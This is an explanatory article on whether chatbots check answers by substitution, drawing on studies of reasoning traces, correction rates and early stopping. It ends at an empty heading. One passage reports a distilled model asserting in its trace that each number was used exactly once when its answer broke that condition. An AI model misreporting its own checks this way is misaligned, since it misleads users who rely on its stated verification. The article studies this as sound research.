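# Self-verification in language models: why chatbots rarely check an answer by substituting it back into the problem

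## What does checking an answer by substitution involve, and what can it catch?

In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own answer, or one step towards it, is correct. People bring chatbots many problems with definite answers, from school algebra to staff rotas. A good share of those answers can easily be checked by substitution, which means putting the answer back into the original problem and seeing whether every stated condition holds. Chatbots often state a result without doing this.

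This test is called a substitution check. Some papers call it backward verification because it runs from the answer back to the question. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as testing a candidate answer (one that a model has reached but not yet given as final) against the conditions in the original problem. Other ways of testing an answer expose different mistakes.

### Four checks on one puzzle

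A shop sells a bat and a ball for 1.10 together. The bat is 1.00 dearer than the ball, and the puzzle is to work out the ball's price. The answer that tends to come to mind first is 0.10.

A substitution check on 0.10 starts by assuming that the ball costs 0.10. The bat costs 1.00 more, or 1.10, so the total is 1.20 instead of the required 1.10, and the answer is wrong. If the ball costs 0.05, the bat costs 1.05 and the total is 1.10, so both conditions hold. The check has to test both conditions because a ball at 0.20 and a bat at 0.90 also add up to 1.10, but their prices differ by only 0.70. The check takes no algebra and doesn't require knowing how someone arrived at the answer.

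A forward check goes through the solution to see whether each step follows from the ones before. The answer 0.10 usually comes from a single subtraction, 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. The arithmetic is correct, but subtracting 1.00 gives the price of the ball only if the bat costs 1.00, and in the puzzle 1.00 is the difference between the two prices. The forward check therefore locates the error, while the failed substitution showed only that there was one.

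Zou and colleagues put the idea formally. They break a solution into ordered claims c₁, c₂ and so on, write q for the problem's conditions, and require for each claim that

q ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails", meaning that the claim on the right is true whenever everything on the left is true. Repair starts at the first claim that fails this test, and the claims after it may have lost their support. The check is possible only if the solution shows some working, and in a long solution the checker has many chances to miss a bad step.

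Re-solving means working the problem again from the start and comparing the two answers. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and b = 0.05. That differs from 0.10, so at least one attempt is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone who misreads the puzzle the same way twice will get 0.10 twice.

The last and quickest check is the sanity check, which tests whether an answer is plausible in size, sign, unit or kind. The price of the ball has to be a positive sum of money below 1.10, which rules out −0.05 and 1.50. The check doesn't rule out 0.10, because that is a plausible price.

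### Solutions that algebra adds and loses

In the bat-and-ball puzzle the wrong answer came from a bad step. Algebra has a stranger case, in which every line follows from the one above and a wrong answer still turns up at the end. Take the equation

√(x + 6) = x

Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x + 6 = x², or x² − x − 6 = 0. This factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x is 3 or −2. Substituting 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which is true. Substituting −2 gives √4 = −2, which is false because the root sign means the non-negative root, so −2 is not a solution.

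Squaring introduced the extra value. Since 2 and −2 have the same square, the squared equation is true for a value of x that makes the original false. Mathematicians call such a value an extraneous solution. A forward check can easily miss it, because the working correctly shows that any solution must be 3 or −2, but not that both are solutions. Substitution tests each value in the original equation.

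The answer has to be substituted into the *original* equation, though. The value −2 satisfies x + 6 = x², with 4 on each side, so a solver who checks it against the second line instead of the first will accept a wrong answer.

Dividing both sides of an equation by a variable can lose a solution. Given x² = 9x, a solver might divide by x and get x = 9. This passes the substitution check, since 81 = 81, but x = 0 is also a solution. If the task was to find every solution, the answer is incomplete, and substituting 9 can't reveal that. A forward check of the working can catch the mistake, because dividing by x is valid only when x isn't zero, and the working never considers x = 0 separately.

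### When a wrong answer passes

A substitution check can't catch a misreading of the problem if the equation being checked contains the same misreading. Suppose someone reads the bat-and-ball puzzle as if the bat cost 1.00 and writes b + 1.00 = 1.10. The result, 0.10, satisfies that equation, so the check is done correctly but misses the mistake, because the equation describes a different puzzle. Checking 0.10 against the original wording would help, provided that the solver reads it correctly the second time.

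A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct because a quarter of 64 is 16. Striking out the threes in 13/36 leaves 1/6, which is wrong because a sixth of 36 is 6, not 13. The flaw may not matter to someone who wants only the value of 16/64, but it should matter to a student who means to use the method again. Zou and colleagues note that passing a backward check does not show that the reasoning is sound or that the answer includes every solution, so they pair it with a forward check.

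The check is also a calculation, so a mistake in adding 0.10 and 1.10 could make a wrong answer pass or a right one fail. When judging a chatbot, it therefore helps to ask separately whether it checks its answer and whether that check could have exposed the error.

### Which problems allow a full test

Substitution is a full test when a problem is a list of conditions and any answer that meets all of them is correct. Examples include finding one solution of an equation, splitting a number into factors, and drawing up a rota in which nobody works two shifts at once. A completed Sudoku grid is correct if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and the printed digits are all still in place. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that solving the puzzle can be painstaking, while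 checking a finished one takes seconds.

Substitution can only partly check the answer to an optimisation problem. If someone claims to have found the shortest route through twenty cities, substitution can confirm that the route visits every city and that the distances add up to the claimed length, but it can't rule out a shorter route. If the task is instead to find a route under 2,000 kilometres, substitution can test the answer fully, because the length is now one more condition to meet. "Find all" tasks also allow only a partial check, since every listed solution may pass while another is missing, as x² = 9x showed. Zou and colleagues therefore include requirements for all solutions, complete counts and global extrema (the largest or smallest value overall) among the claims that a forward check has to cover.

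With counting questions, there may be hardly anything to substitute into. There are 56 ways to choose three people from eight, but the problem contains no equation or constraint into which one could put 56. A careful solver might count again by another method, or try the same method on a case small enough to list in full, such as choosing three people from four, where the answer is 4. In a proof, the conclusion is already given in the question, so one needs a forward check of the steps leading to it. A recalled fact, such as 1648 for the Peace of Westphalia, usually comes with no conditions to check it against. A sanity check would rule out 1948, but one has to look up the date to tell 1648 from 1646.

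### Why checking can cost less than finding

Try to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn: 2, 3, 5, 7 and onwards. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder. The 23rd is 83, and it goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the result takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. (The words "greater than 1" matter, since 1 × 8051 also multiplies back correctly.)

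A shortcut for factoring 8051 is to write it as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This works well here because the two factors are close together. How much work it takes to find an answer therefore depends on the methods the solver knows, and for a small number, finding the answer may take only slightly more work than checking it.

Finding the factors of a large number can take enormously more work than checking them. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two factors of a 270-digit number from a set of public factoring challenges. He found them on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. A GPU-year is the work of one graphics processor running for a year. To check the result, a laptop has to multiply two 135-digit numbers, which takes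 far less than a second. A reader can even do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391. Matching final digits don't prove the factorisation, but a mismatch would have disproved it.

Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no questions with this property NP. Whenever the answer to an NP question is yes, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given any evidence.

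In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

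No one has proved whether P and NP are the same class. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe they differ, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in that at 96%. Any gap may be narrower than many had supposed. Aaronson also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held, roughly, that some NP problems need a number of steps exponential in their size.

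The claim that chatbots judge answers better than they produce them needs its own evidence. Counting the steps in a check shows how much work it takes for a program that never makes mistakes, but a language model may misread the problem or get the arithmetic wrong while checking, just as it may while solving.

### Where a check fits in a model's output

Almost all chat models write one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model takes the conversation so far as input and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

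In this basic procedure, the model doesn't go back and edit what it has written. If a reply opens with "The ball costs 0.10", any written check has to come afterwards, and a correction will look like a retraction. For the bat and ball, the check might be another sentence or two about a bat at 1.10 and a total of 1.20. The model doesn't have to write them and can produce the end-of-reply token straight after the answer.

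A reasoning trace is working text that a model writes before its final answer. Chat products often hide it from the user or show only a summary. In the trace, a model can reach 0.10, substitute it into the puzzle, get a total of 1.20, and start again. If the trace is hidden, the user sees only the final answer, 0.05. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long trace before they answer. A chat model that answers directly may still write out its steps and include a check, but it does so in the reply, where the user sees all of it.

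The difference is often a setting rather than a separate product. Many chatbots have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, and developers using a model's programming interface can often also choose how much effort it puts into thinking. Zou and colleagues ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash without thinking and with thinking at high effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini without thinking and with thinking at low effort. Saying that a chatbot "doesn't check its answers" therefore means little unless we know which mode it was in. Even then, if the model's trace is hidden and the user sees only a bare answer, the user can't tell whether the model tested it first.

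## Do chatbots check their answers before giving them?

The absence of a check in a chatbot's answer is good evidence that the model wrote none, but only when thinking is off. Suppose a chatbot answers the bat-and-ball question with just "The ball costs 0.05". With thinking off, that sentence is everything the model wrote, so it wrote no check, though the network might still have tested the result internally. With thinking on, the same sentence may come at the end of a long trace in which the model tried 0.10, substituted it into the puzzle, got 1.20 and started again. Seeing a summary of the trace helps only a little, because a summary can easily leave out a one-line check.

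In a third case, the reply includes a line such as "Check: 0.05 + 1.05 = 1.10". The user can see that the model wrote a check but can't tell whether it influenced the answer, especially if the answer comes before the check. This line also tests only the total, not the difference between the two prices.

Researchers need to read whole traces to count checks, so they mostly study open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. All the studies in this section use such models. None measures checking in a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the numbers may not apply to the best-known chatbots.

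### Counting words such as "wait"

The easiest way to look for checks is to search a trace for phrases such as "wait", "hmm" or "let me check". A program can do this for millions of traces, but it will miss any check that the model words differently, and it will count a "wait" even when no check follows.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested the link by blocking the words. They used two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its larger model R1. Their list had about thirty words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "oops". In one condition, the software gave zero probability to any token that would complete a listed word, so the models could not write it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini then sorted the responses by whether the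 model had reflected before reaching an answer, after reaching one, or not at all.

On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, blocking the listed words turned almost none of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses into unreflective ones, because the model rephrased. One response to a problem about apple trees contained none of the listed words, but in it the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the question, and changed its answer from 170 to 350 because it had left out the sister's apples.

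Yu and colleagues also tried prompting the models to avoid the words. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, this could make "wait" more frequent. On GSM8K, the same kind of instruction moved many of the larger model's reflective responses into the unreflective group. So a prompt can change how much a model reflects, but counting words is a poor way to tell whether it did.

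Word lists also pick up a lot of text unrelated to checking. This one includes "I", "let" and "using", which turn up in any worked solution. Even "wait" is ambiguous. A trace printed in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains "Wait, 77 is the biggest number here", which is an observation about the puzzle, not a check.

### Having another model label the checks

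A second method is to give the trace to another language model, with a definition of checking, and have it count the checks. This model can recognise a check in any wording, which solves the main problem with word lists. But the count then depends on the definition, and researchers define checking in quite different ways.

Kim and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and took their definition of answer verification from earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues. Under this definition, the model verifies an answer when it explicitly compares its current result with the target in the trace. The definition suits Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the target is 22 and the model writes that 25 isn't 22, it has done most of a substitution check, though it also has to make sure that it used only the given numbers.

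The definition works less well when there is no target. In one annotated trace, DeepSeek-R1 works on a chemistry question about a series of reactions, and the judge attributed some passages to a voice it described as a critical verifier. In one of those passages, the model corrects itself about a molecule it had treated as aromatic. This is forward checking, but the judge recorded only backtracking for the passage, so the verification count leaves it out.

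Researchers usually audit the judge by having a person label some of the same traces. Kim and colleagues report an agreement of .981 between Gemini and a human rater for answer verification, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .559 for subgoal setting (breaking a task into smaller targets). But the audit covered 80 traces, and 50 of them came from a small model in training, mostly or entirely on puzzles such as Countdown, where a check has an obvious form. Agreement on the 30 general problems alone could be lower.

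Even a perfect audit wouldn't show whether the checks were accurate. In one trace from the Countdown training, a model with 3 billion parameters tries to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It makes eight attempts, and the judge counts each as a verification. In the fifth attempt, the model miscalculates 66 + 44 + 56 − 3 as 164. In the seventh, it adds the same three numbers in a different order, subtracts 3 and correctly gets 163. The model rightly rejects all eight attempts but then suggests that the puzzle may be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14.

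Showing a judge model the correct answer can also bias its labels. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces for nine kinds of behaviour, and they showed it the correct answer along with each trace. One label was for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. Among the text-only models, traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time and traces without it 20.0% of the time. I suspect GPT-4o based the label partly on whether the answer was right. There is some evidence against this, since it gave the label to only 3.4% of the traces it classed as lucky guesses (right answers from wrong reasoning), so it was considering more than the result. The people who checked 120 of the traces by hand also agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 yes-or-no decisions. I would still trust the labels more if GPT-4o hadn't seen the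 correct answers.

### Ordinary models and reasoning models

With those cautions, reasoning models do behave differently from ordinary ones. Nyandwi and colleagues compared fifteen small models of both kinds, mostly from the same families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The six benchmarks covered logic, mathematics, general knowledge and questions about images. Depending on the benchmark, the reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses and the ordinary models in 3–15%. The reasoning models also considered alternatives more often (22–52% against 4–18%).

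Self-correction is an imperfect measure of checking. The label applies when a model revises an earlier step or claim, so it covers corrective checks, which replace a wrong result, but not confirmatory checks, which leave the result unchanged. A model that substitutes 0.05 into the puzzle, finds that both conditions hold and stops has properly checked its answer without correcting anything. The 3–15% figure for ordinary models therefore doesn't estimate how often they check.

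Kim and colleagues counted verification itself in larger models, running 8,262 problems through two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary ones. The ordinary models included DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which share a base model with R1 and QwQ respectively. In a statistical model of how the two kinds differ, the direct path from "reasoning model" to verification is −0.673 checks per trace, which at first sight suggests that reasoning models check less.

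That figure, −0.67, is the difference that remains after the statistical model has accounted for eight conversational behaviours, such as asking questions and disagreeing, some of which go along with checking. Reasoning models do far more of these. The overall difference therefore also includes the contribution of those behaviours, which is calculated by multiplying the extra amount of each by its coefficient for verification and adding the results. With the published coefficients, that contribution is about +1.85, so reasoning models make roughly 1.2 more checks per trace overall (1.85 − 0.67). The estimate is rough because several of the coefficients are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

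The largest part of the +1.85 comes from giving information and opinions, which mostly reflects the length of a trace. R1 gave information about 30 times per trace on average, and V3 about 8 times. Longer traces also have more room for checks.

Length matters for a related behaviour too. Kim and colleagues counted conflicts of perspective, which include remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right". R1 averaged 3.19 of these per trace, compared with 1.50 for V3, and QwQ averaged 5.27, compared with 0.97 for Qwen-2.5-32B. In a comparison of answers to the same problem, adjusted for length, QwQ was still 29 percentage points more likely than Qwen-2.5-32B to show more than one conflict. The gap between R1 and V3 shrank to about one point, which could be chance. So R1 may object to its own work more often than V3 mainly because it writes more. That hardly matters to a user who wants a checked answer,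 since an extra check is useful whether or not it comes with a lot of extra text.

### When an answer ignores a condition

A reasoning model can also write a trace and still skip an easy check. Kim and colleagues gave Countdown puzzles to a model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One puzzle asked for 75 from the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77, using each number only once. The model answered

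(77 − 46) + (54 / 2.5) + (52 × 1.5) − 3

This answer breaks both conditions, because it uses 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which aren't among the given numbers, and comes to 127.6. Yet the model wrote in its trace that the approach "ensures that each number is used exactly once". A reader who skimmed the trace might mistake that sentence for a check, but the model only asserted that the condition held.

The researchers then ran the puzzle again while amplifying a feature in the network associated with expressions of surprise. This time the model tried many combinations and arrived at (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). It then did a complete substitution check, working out that 100 − 25 = 75, which matched the target, and confirming that it had used each of the four numbers once.

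Both traces are hand-picked, so they can't show how often either thing happens. Without the amplification, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 Countdown puzzles, even though each answer takes only a few sums to test. The other 72.9% isn't the rate at which the model skipped checking, because in some failures it may have checked badly or found no answer to check.

In the apple problem from Yu and colleagues, the model ignored a condition in a different way, by leaving the sister's apples out of its calculation. Substituting its answer, 170, into the same incomplete calculation would have confirmed that answer. The model detected the omission only when it reread the question.

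### How many of the checks are substitutions?

None of these studies counts substitution checks separately. Nyandwi and colleagues have no label for verification among their nine main behaviours. Yu and colleagues group verification with the search for alternative solutions. Kim and colleagues' verifications are close to substitutions on Countdown, but many of their general problems have little to substitute an answer into.

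Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a separate count in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model that could already write reasoning traces, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one. They then examined the model's traces on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, from before and after this training. They used GPT-5.4 to split the traces into steps and give each step one of eight labels.

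The instructions to GPT-5.4 define verification as checking an already computed result against a known constraint or condition. Working out the same conclusion a second time goes under "other", along with repetition and filler. The verification label covers substitution checks on a final answer, but also tests of intermediate results and of whether a result has a plausible size.

By this count, verification made up 5.3% of steps before the training and 8.1% after it. These figures don't measure the share of answers the model checked. A fifty-step trace with one decisive check at the end would score 2%, while a trace that tested every intermediate result but never the final answer could score much higher.

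The labelling rules probably also miss some checks. After choosing a label, GPT-5.4 had to change it to "other" if the step's conclusion had appeared earlier in the trace, even if the step looked like verification. For example, a model might reach 0.05, work out that the bat costs 1.05 and the total is 1.10, and write "so the ball costs 0.05". That conclusion isn't new, so the step could count as "other". A check that exposes an error is less likely to be relabelled, because its conclusion is new.

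This also affects the comparison. Verification rose by 2.8 percentage points, but "other" fell from 21.4% to 14.2% of steps, and some of that drop may have been in confirmatory checks. The training therefore raised the share of steps that GPT-5.4 labelled as verification, but the share of all checks, including confirmatory ones, could have risen or fallen.

The evidence that ordinary models rarely correct themselves visibly is stronger than the evidence that models rarely check answers by substitution. To measure substitution directly, researchers would need problems whose answers can be fully tested, complete traces, and a label for each final answer recording whether the model put it back into the original conditions. They would also have to run the same model with thinking on and off.

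## Do the checks in reasoning traces change the answer?

The checks in reasoning traces usually don't change the answer. Once a reasoning model has written down an answer, most of the later text in its trace repeats or supports that answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues measured this in *First Try Matters* (2025), using eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Their results don't show that the checks are useless, although they are often read that way.

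### What comes after the first answer

Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. The easiest set was MATH500, where the best models score above 95%. The hardest were AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each. The models attempted every AIME problem 32 times, so these 60 problems account for more than half of the traces.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and marked every line that stated a candidate answer. A program then compared each candidate with the known answer. Four people reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and accepted about 94%.

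Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Suppose a trace on the bat-and-ball puzzle gives 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.05 again. The reflection between 0.10 and 0.05 is corrective, and the one between the two 0.05s is confirmatory. A reflection followed by a repeat of the wrong answer, 0.10, would also count as confirmatory.

Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

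The counting method inflates the confirmatory share somewhat. gpt-oss-120b was instructed to record every restatement of an answer, so if a model gives 0.05 and then writes "therefore, the answer is 0.05", the repetition counts as a confirmatory reflection even though the model checked nothing. The same count includes real checks of every kind, whether the model substituted the answer, solved the problem again or reread its working.

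### How many answers needed correcting?

Most first answers were right and so needed no correction. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B got its first candidate wrong in 7.8% of traces. It gave an average of 6.94 candidates per trace, or about six reflections after the first candidate. If it had corrected every wrong first answer at the next attempt, only about 1.3% of its reflections would have been corrective. A corrective share below 2% is therefore compatible with perfect checking on MATH500.

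On AIME 2025, the same model's first candidate answer was wrong in 32.1% of traces, with fewer than three reflections per trace. If the model had corrected every wrong answer, about 12% of its reflections would have been corrections, so a figure near 2% would mean that it left most of its errors uncorrected.

The correction rate, the share of wrong answers that a checking procedure makes right, is more useful. The published accuracies set a minimum for it. The gain in accuracy from the first answer to the final one equals the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, so the share corrected must be at least as large as the gain. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, so it corrected at least two thirds of its wrong answers (5.2 of 7.8 percentage points). Across the eight models, this minimum ranges from 29% to 67%.

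On the two AIME sets, the same calculation gives at most 10%, and one model's final answers on AIME 2024 were slightly less accurate than its first ones. The true correction rate could be higher if the models also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

The MATH500 figures probably overstate how often checks correct a wrong answer. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 5–16% of first answers on MATH500 were counted as wrong, so some of those may have been intermediate values that gpt-oss-120b mistook for answers.

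### Checks on the way to an answer

The "first try" in the paper's title can be long. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,705 after it. If the model fixed a mistake before giving that first answer, the fix counts towards the answer's accuracy, not as a correction.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in whole traces from four reasoning models. Reflective steps, in which the model assessed its own reasoning, often made up about a third of the trace or more. Some of these changed the strategy, while others rechecked an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks were about 40–58% of the reflective steps, depending on the benchmark, and 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

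The labelling rules put a check in that group whenever the result stayed the same, even if the result was wrong. The 85–95% therefore includes both checks that confirmed a right result and checks that missed an error. The rules also group substituting values back with other rechecks, such as recomputing a result and looking for counterexamples, so the figure doesn't measure substitution separately.

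A human expert who labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps found 482 rechecks, of which 54 (11%) were corrective, a much higher share than in Kang and colleagues' study. The two studies count different things, but one would expect this gap if models catch many of their mistakes before they reach an answer.

More direct evidence comes from *ReasoningFlow*, in which Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it relies on. The traces came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones working on AIME 2024, graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and a debating task. The models made 19.1 local checks per trace, in which they tested a step soon after writing it, and checked the final answer 6.1 times.

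Where a local check explicitly contradicted an earlier step, another model judged 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements correct. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These figures leave out local checks that confirmed a step or missed an error, so they don't measure how often local checking succeeds overall. Many of the corrections appear to have been unnecessary, because most of the original steps were judged correct.

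Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Only 14.4% led to a wrong final answer.

### Stopping early and suppressing checks

Removing the checks from a reasoning trace can lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested early stopping, which ends the trace before the model would. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

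With early stopping, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The removed text had corrected at least 3.0 of those 5.6 points, or just over half. On the AIME sets, the equivalent figure is 17–19%. This comparison may also contain extraction errors, because the detector was trained on sentences labelled by gpt-oss-120b and could have stopped some traces at an intermediate value. The gap between easy and hard problems is narrower than in the earlier calculation, but in the same direction.

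Kang and colleagues then added a classifier that reads only the problem and predicts whether further reflection is likely to help. For problems where it was, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. The token saving fell to 24.5%, and the accuracy loss fell to 2.9 points.

Long and colleagues suppressed individual checks without stopping the trace. They first collected about 10,000 past checks, each labelled by whether it had corrected anything. When a classifier detected that the model was starting a recheck, the software found the 30 stored checks with the most similar surrounding text. If more than 80% of those had changed nothing, it added a sentence to the trace saying that the result needed no further checking and the model should proceed. When the sentence was the weaker "No need to check", the model sometimes started checking again.

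This selective method cut tokens by about 8–9% on average in three models and changed average accuracy by −0.9 to +0.6 points. Suppressing every detected recheck cut tokens by 11–13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, where the selective method saved 16.8%. Many rechecks are therefore unnecessary, but some do catch errors.

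Experiments that block words such as "wait" provide weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues found that blocking these words often improved results. When they told their 1.5-billion-parameter model to avoid them, its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 28.0% to 33.1%. But their models often kept reflecting using different words, so the gain doesn't show what happens when a model stops checking.

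### Does training on more checks help?

Reasoning models that write longer traces tend to be more accurate, which is hard to explain if most of the extra text changes nothing. Kang and colleagues looked for an explanation in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off at the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that wrote the trace then finished the response from each cut.

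This gave six training sets, each with 28 million tokens. Shorter traces leave room for more problems, so the set with traces cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems and the set with traces cut at the sixth covered 3,405. The researchers trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

Training on the longer traces from Qwen3-8B gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shorter ones, even though the longer traces covered half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and text after the first answer for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from later text. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. But their measurements don't rule out that the trained models became better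 at catching mistakes before the first answer.

The longer traces contained almost no corrections for the models to imitate, because each trace had to end in the right answer wherever the researchers cut it. Kang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with about 6,000 problems, each with one trace containing a correction and one with only right answers. They varied the share of corrective traces from 0% to 100%, but this made no consistent difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right 5.0–5.9% of the time for Llama and 3.6–4.6% for Qwen.

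Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising the accuracy of their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but the contribution of later text by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### Why the first solution tends to be the best

After solving a problem, a model sometimes solves it again by another method. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a trace with later ones. Most of the later solutions are attempts to solve the problem again, so the results provide little evidence about checking an answer by substitution.

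On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they excluded cases where both the first and the later solutions were right. Of the remaining cases, 75–83% had only wrong solutions. In 13–21%, the first solution was right and a later one was wrong, and the reverse happened in 0.9–7.1%. Based on these shares, between 1% and 8% of wrong first solutions were later corrected, which fits the low correction rates on AIME in Kang and colleagues' data.

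The 13–21% excludes traces in which both solutions are right, so it differs from the damage rate, which is the share of right answers that a checking procedure makes wrong. If both solutions are right in 70 of 100 traces, 13% of the other 30 is about 4 traces. The later solutions would then have made 4 of the 74 answers that were right at first wrong, or roughly 5%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by tracing each error to an earlier error that probably caused it, which groups the errors into trees that each start from one original mistake. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained 6.9 trees on average and its later ones 8.1. The later trees were also larger. The last solution had 62.5% fewer reflective passages than the first.

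The researchers also inserted prompts telling the model that an early step was wrong. The model corrected the error 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later ones. In 64.2% of the later cases it changed the wording but kept building on the same mistake, and in 31.1% it made no correction. A later solution is a poor substitute for a fresh attempt because the model generates it from everything it has already written, including its errors.

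Other studies confirm that more reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey and test of ten stopping methods, found more such reversals than random variation in the models' output would produce. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calculated that stopping Qwen3 at the ideal moment would raise its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%. Choosing that moment requires knowing the right answer, though, and the calculation also counts right answers the model reached only in passing.

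A practical stopping rule must work without that knowledge. Jiang and colleagues' rule pauses the model every two steps and asks for its current answer 12 times with each of four differently worded prompts. It ends the thinking only when the same answer dominates under all four. Used alone, this rule changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points across seven models and five benchmarks. On MATH500, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 44%. Kang and colleagues' rule lost 3.8 points because it stopped at the first answer without testing whether that answer was stable. Comparing 48 sampled answers is itself a form of checking, so this result supports using a different kind of check rather than none.

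### What a confirmation is worth

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps, from 314 traces, that models wrote after they had apparently settled on an answer. The answer never changed during those steps. The paper treats this as evidence that the checks aren't genuine, because genuine checks should have led to at least a few revisions. That argument is reasonable if a fair number of the answers were wrong, but if nearly all were right, genuine checks would not have changed them either.

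Even when a check doesn't change the answer, its result can help a user judge whether the answer is right, as long as wrong answers fail the check more often than right ones. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. When their work was correct, their checks reported no error about 90% of the time. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and 72 of those pass. If half of the 20 wrong answers also pass, then 72 of the 82 passing answers are right, so a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 88%. If 18 of the wrong answers pass, then 72 of the 90 passing answers are right, and the chance stays at 80%.

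The share of confirmatory checks can't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, we need to know how often wrong answers pass the checks. We can't determine that from Long and colleagues' labels, which group missed errors with correct confirmations.

The later text may also matter to a reader who wants to follow the reasoning. The survey of stopping methods found that traces cut short could reach a correct answer without enough reasoning to support it. A student may need that reasoning even when it doesn't change the answer.

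### More checks on easier problems

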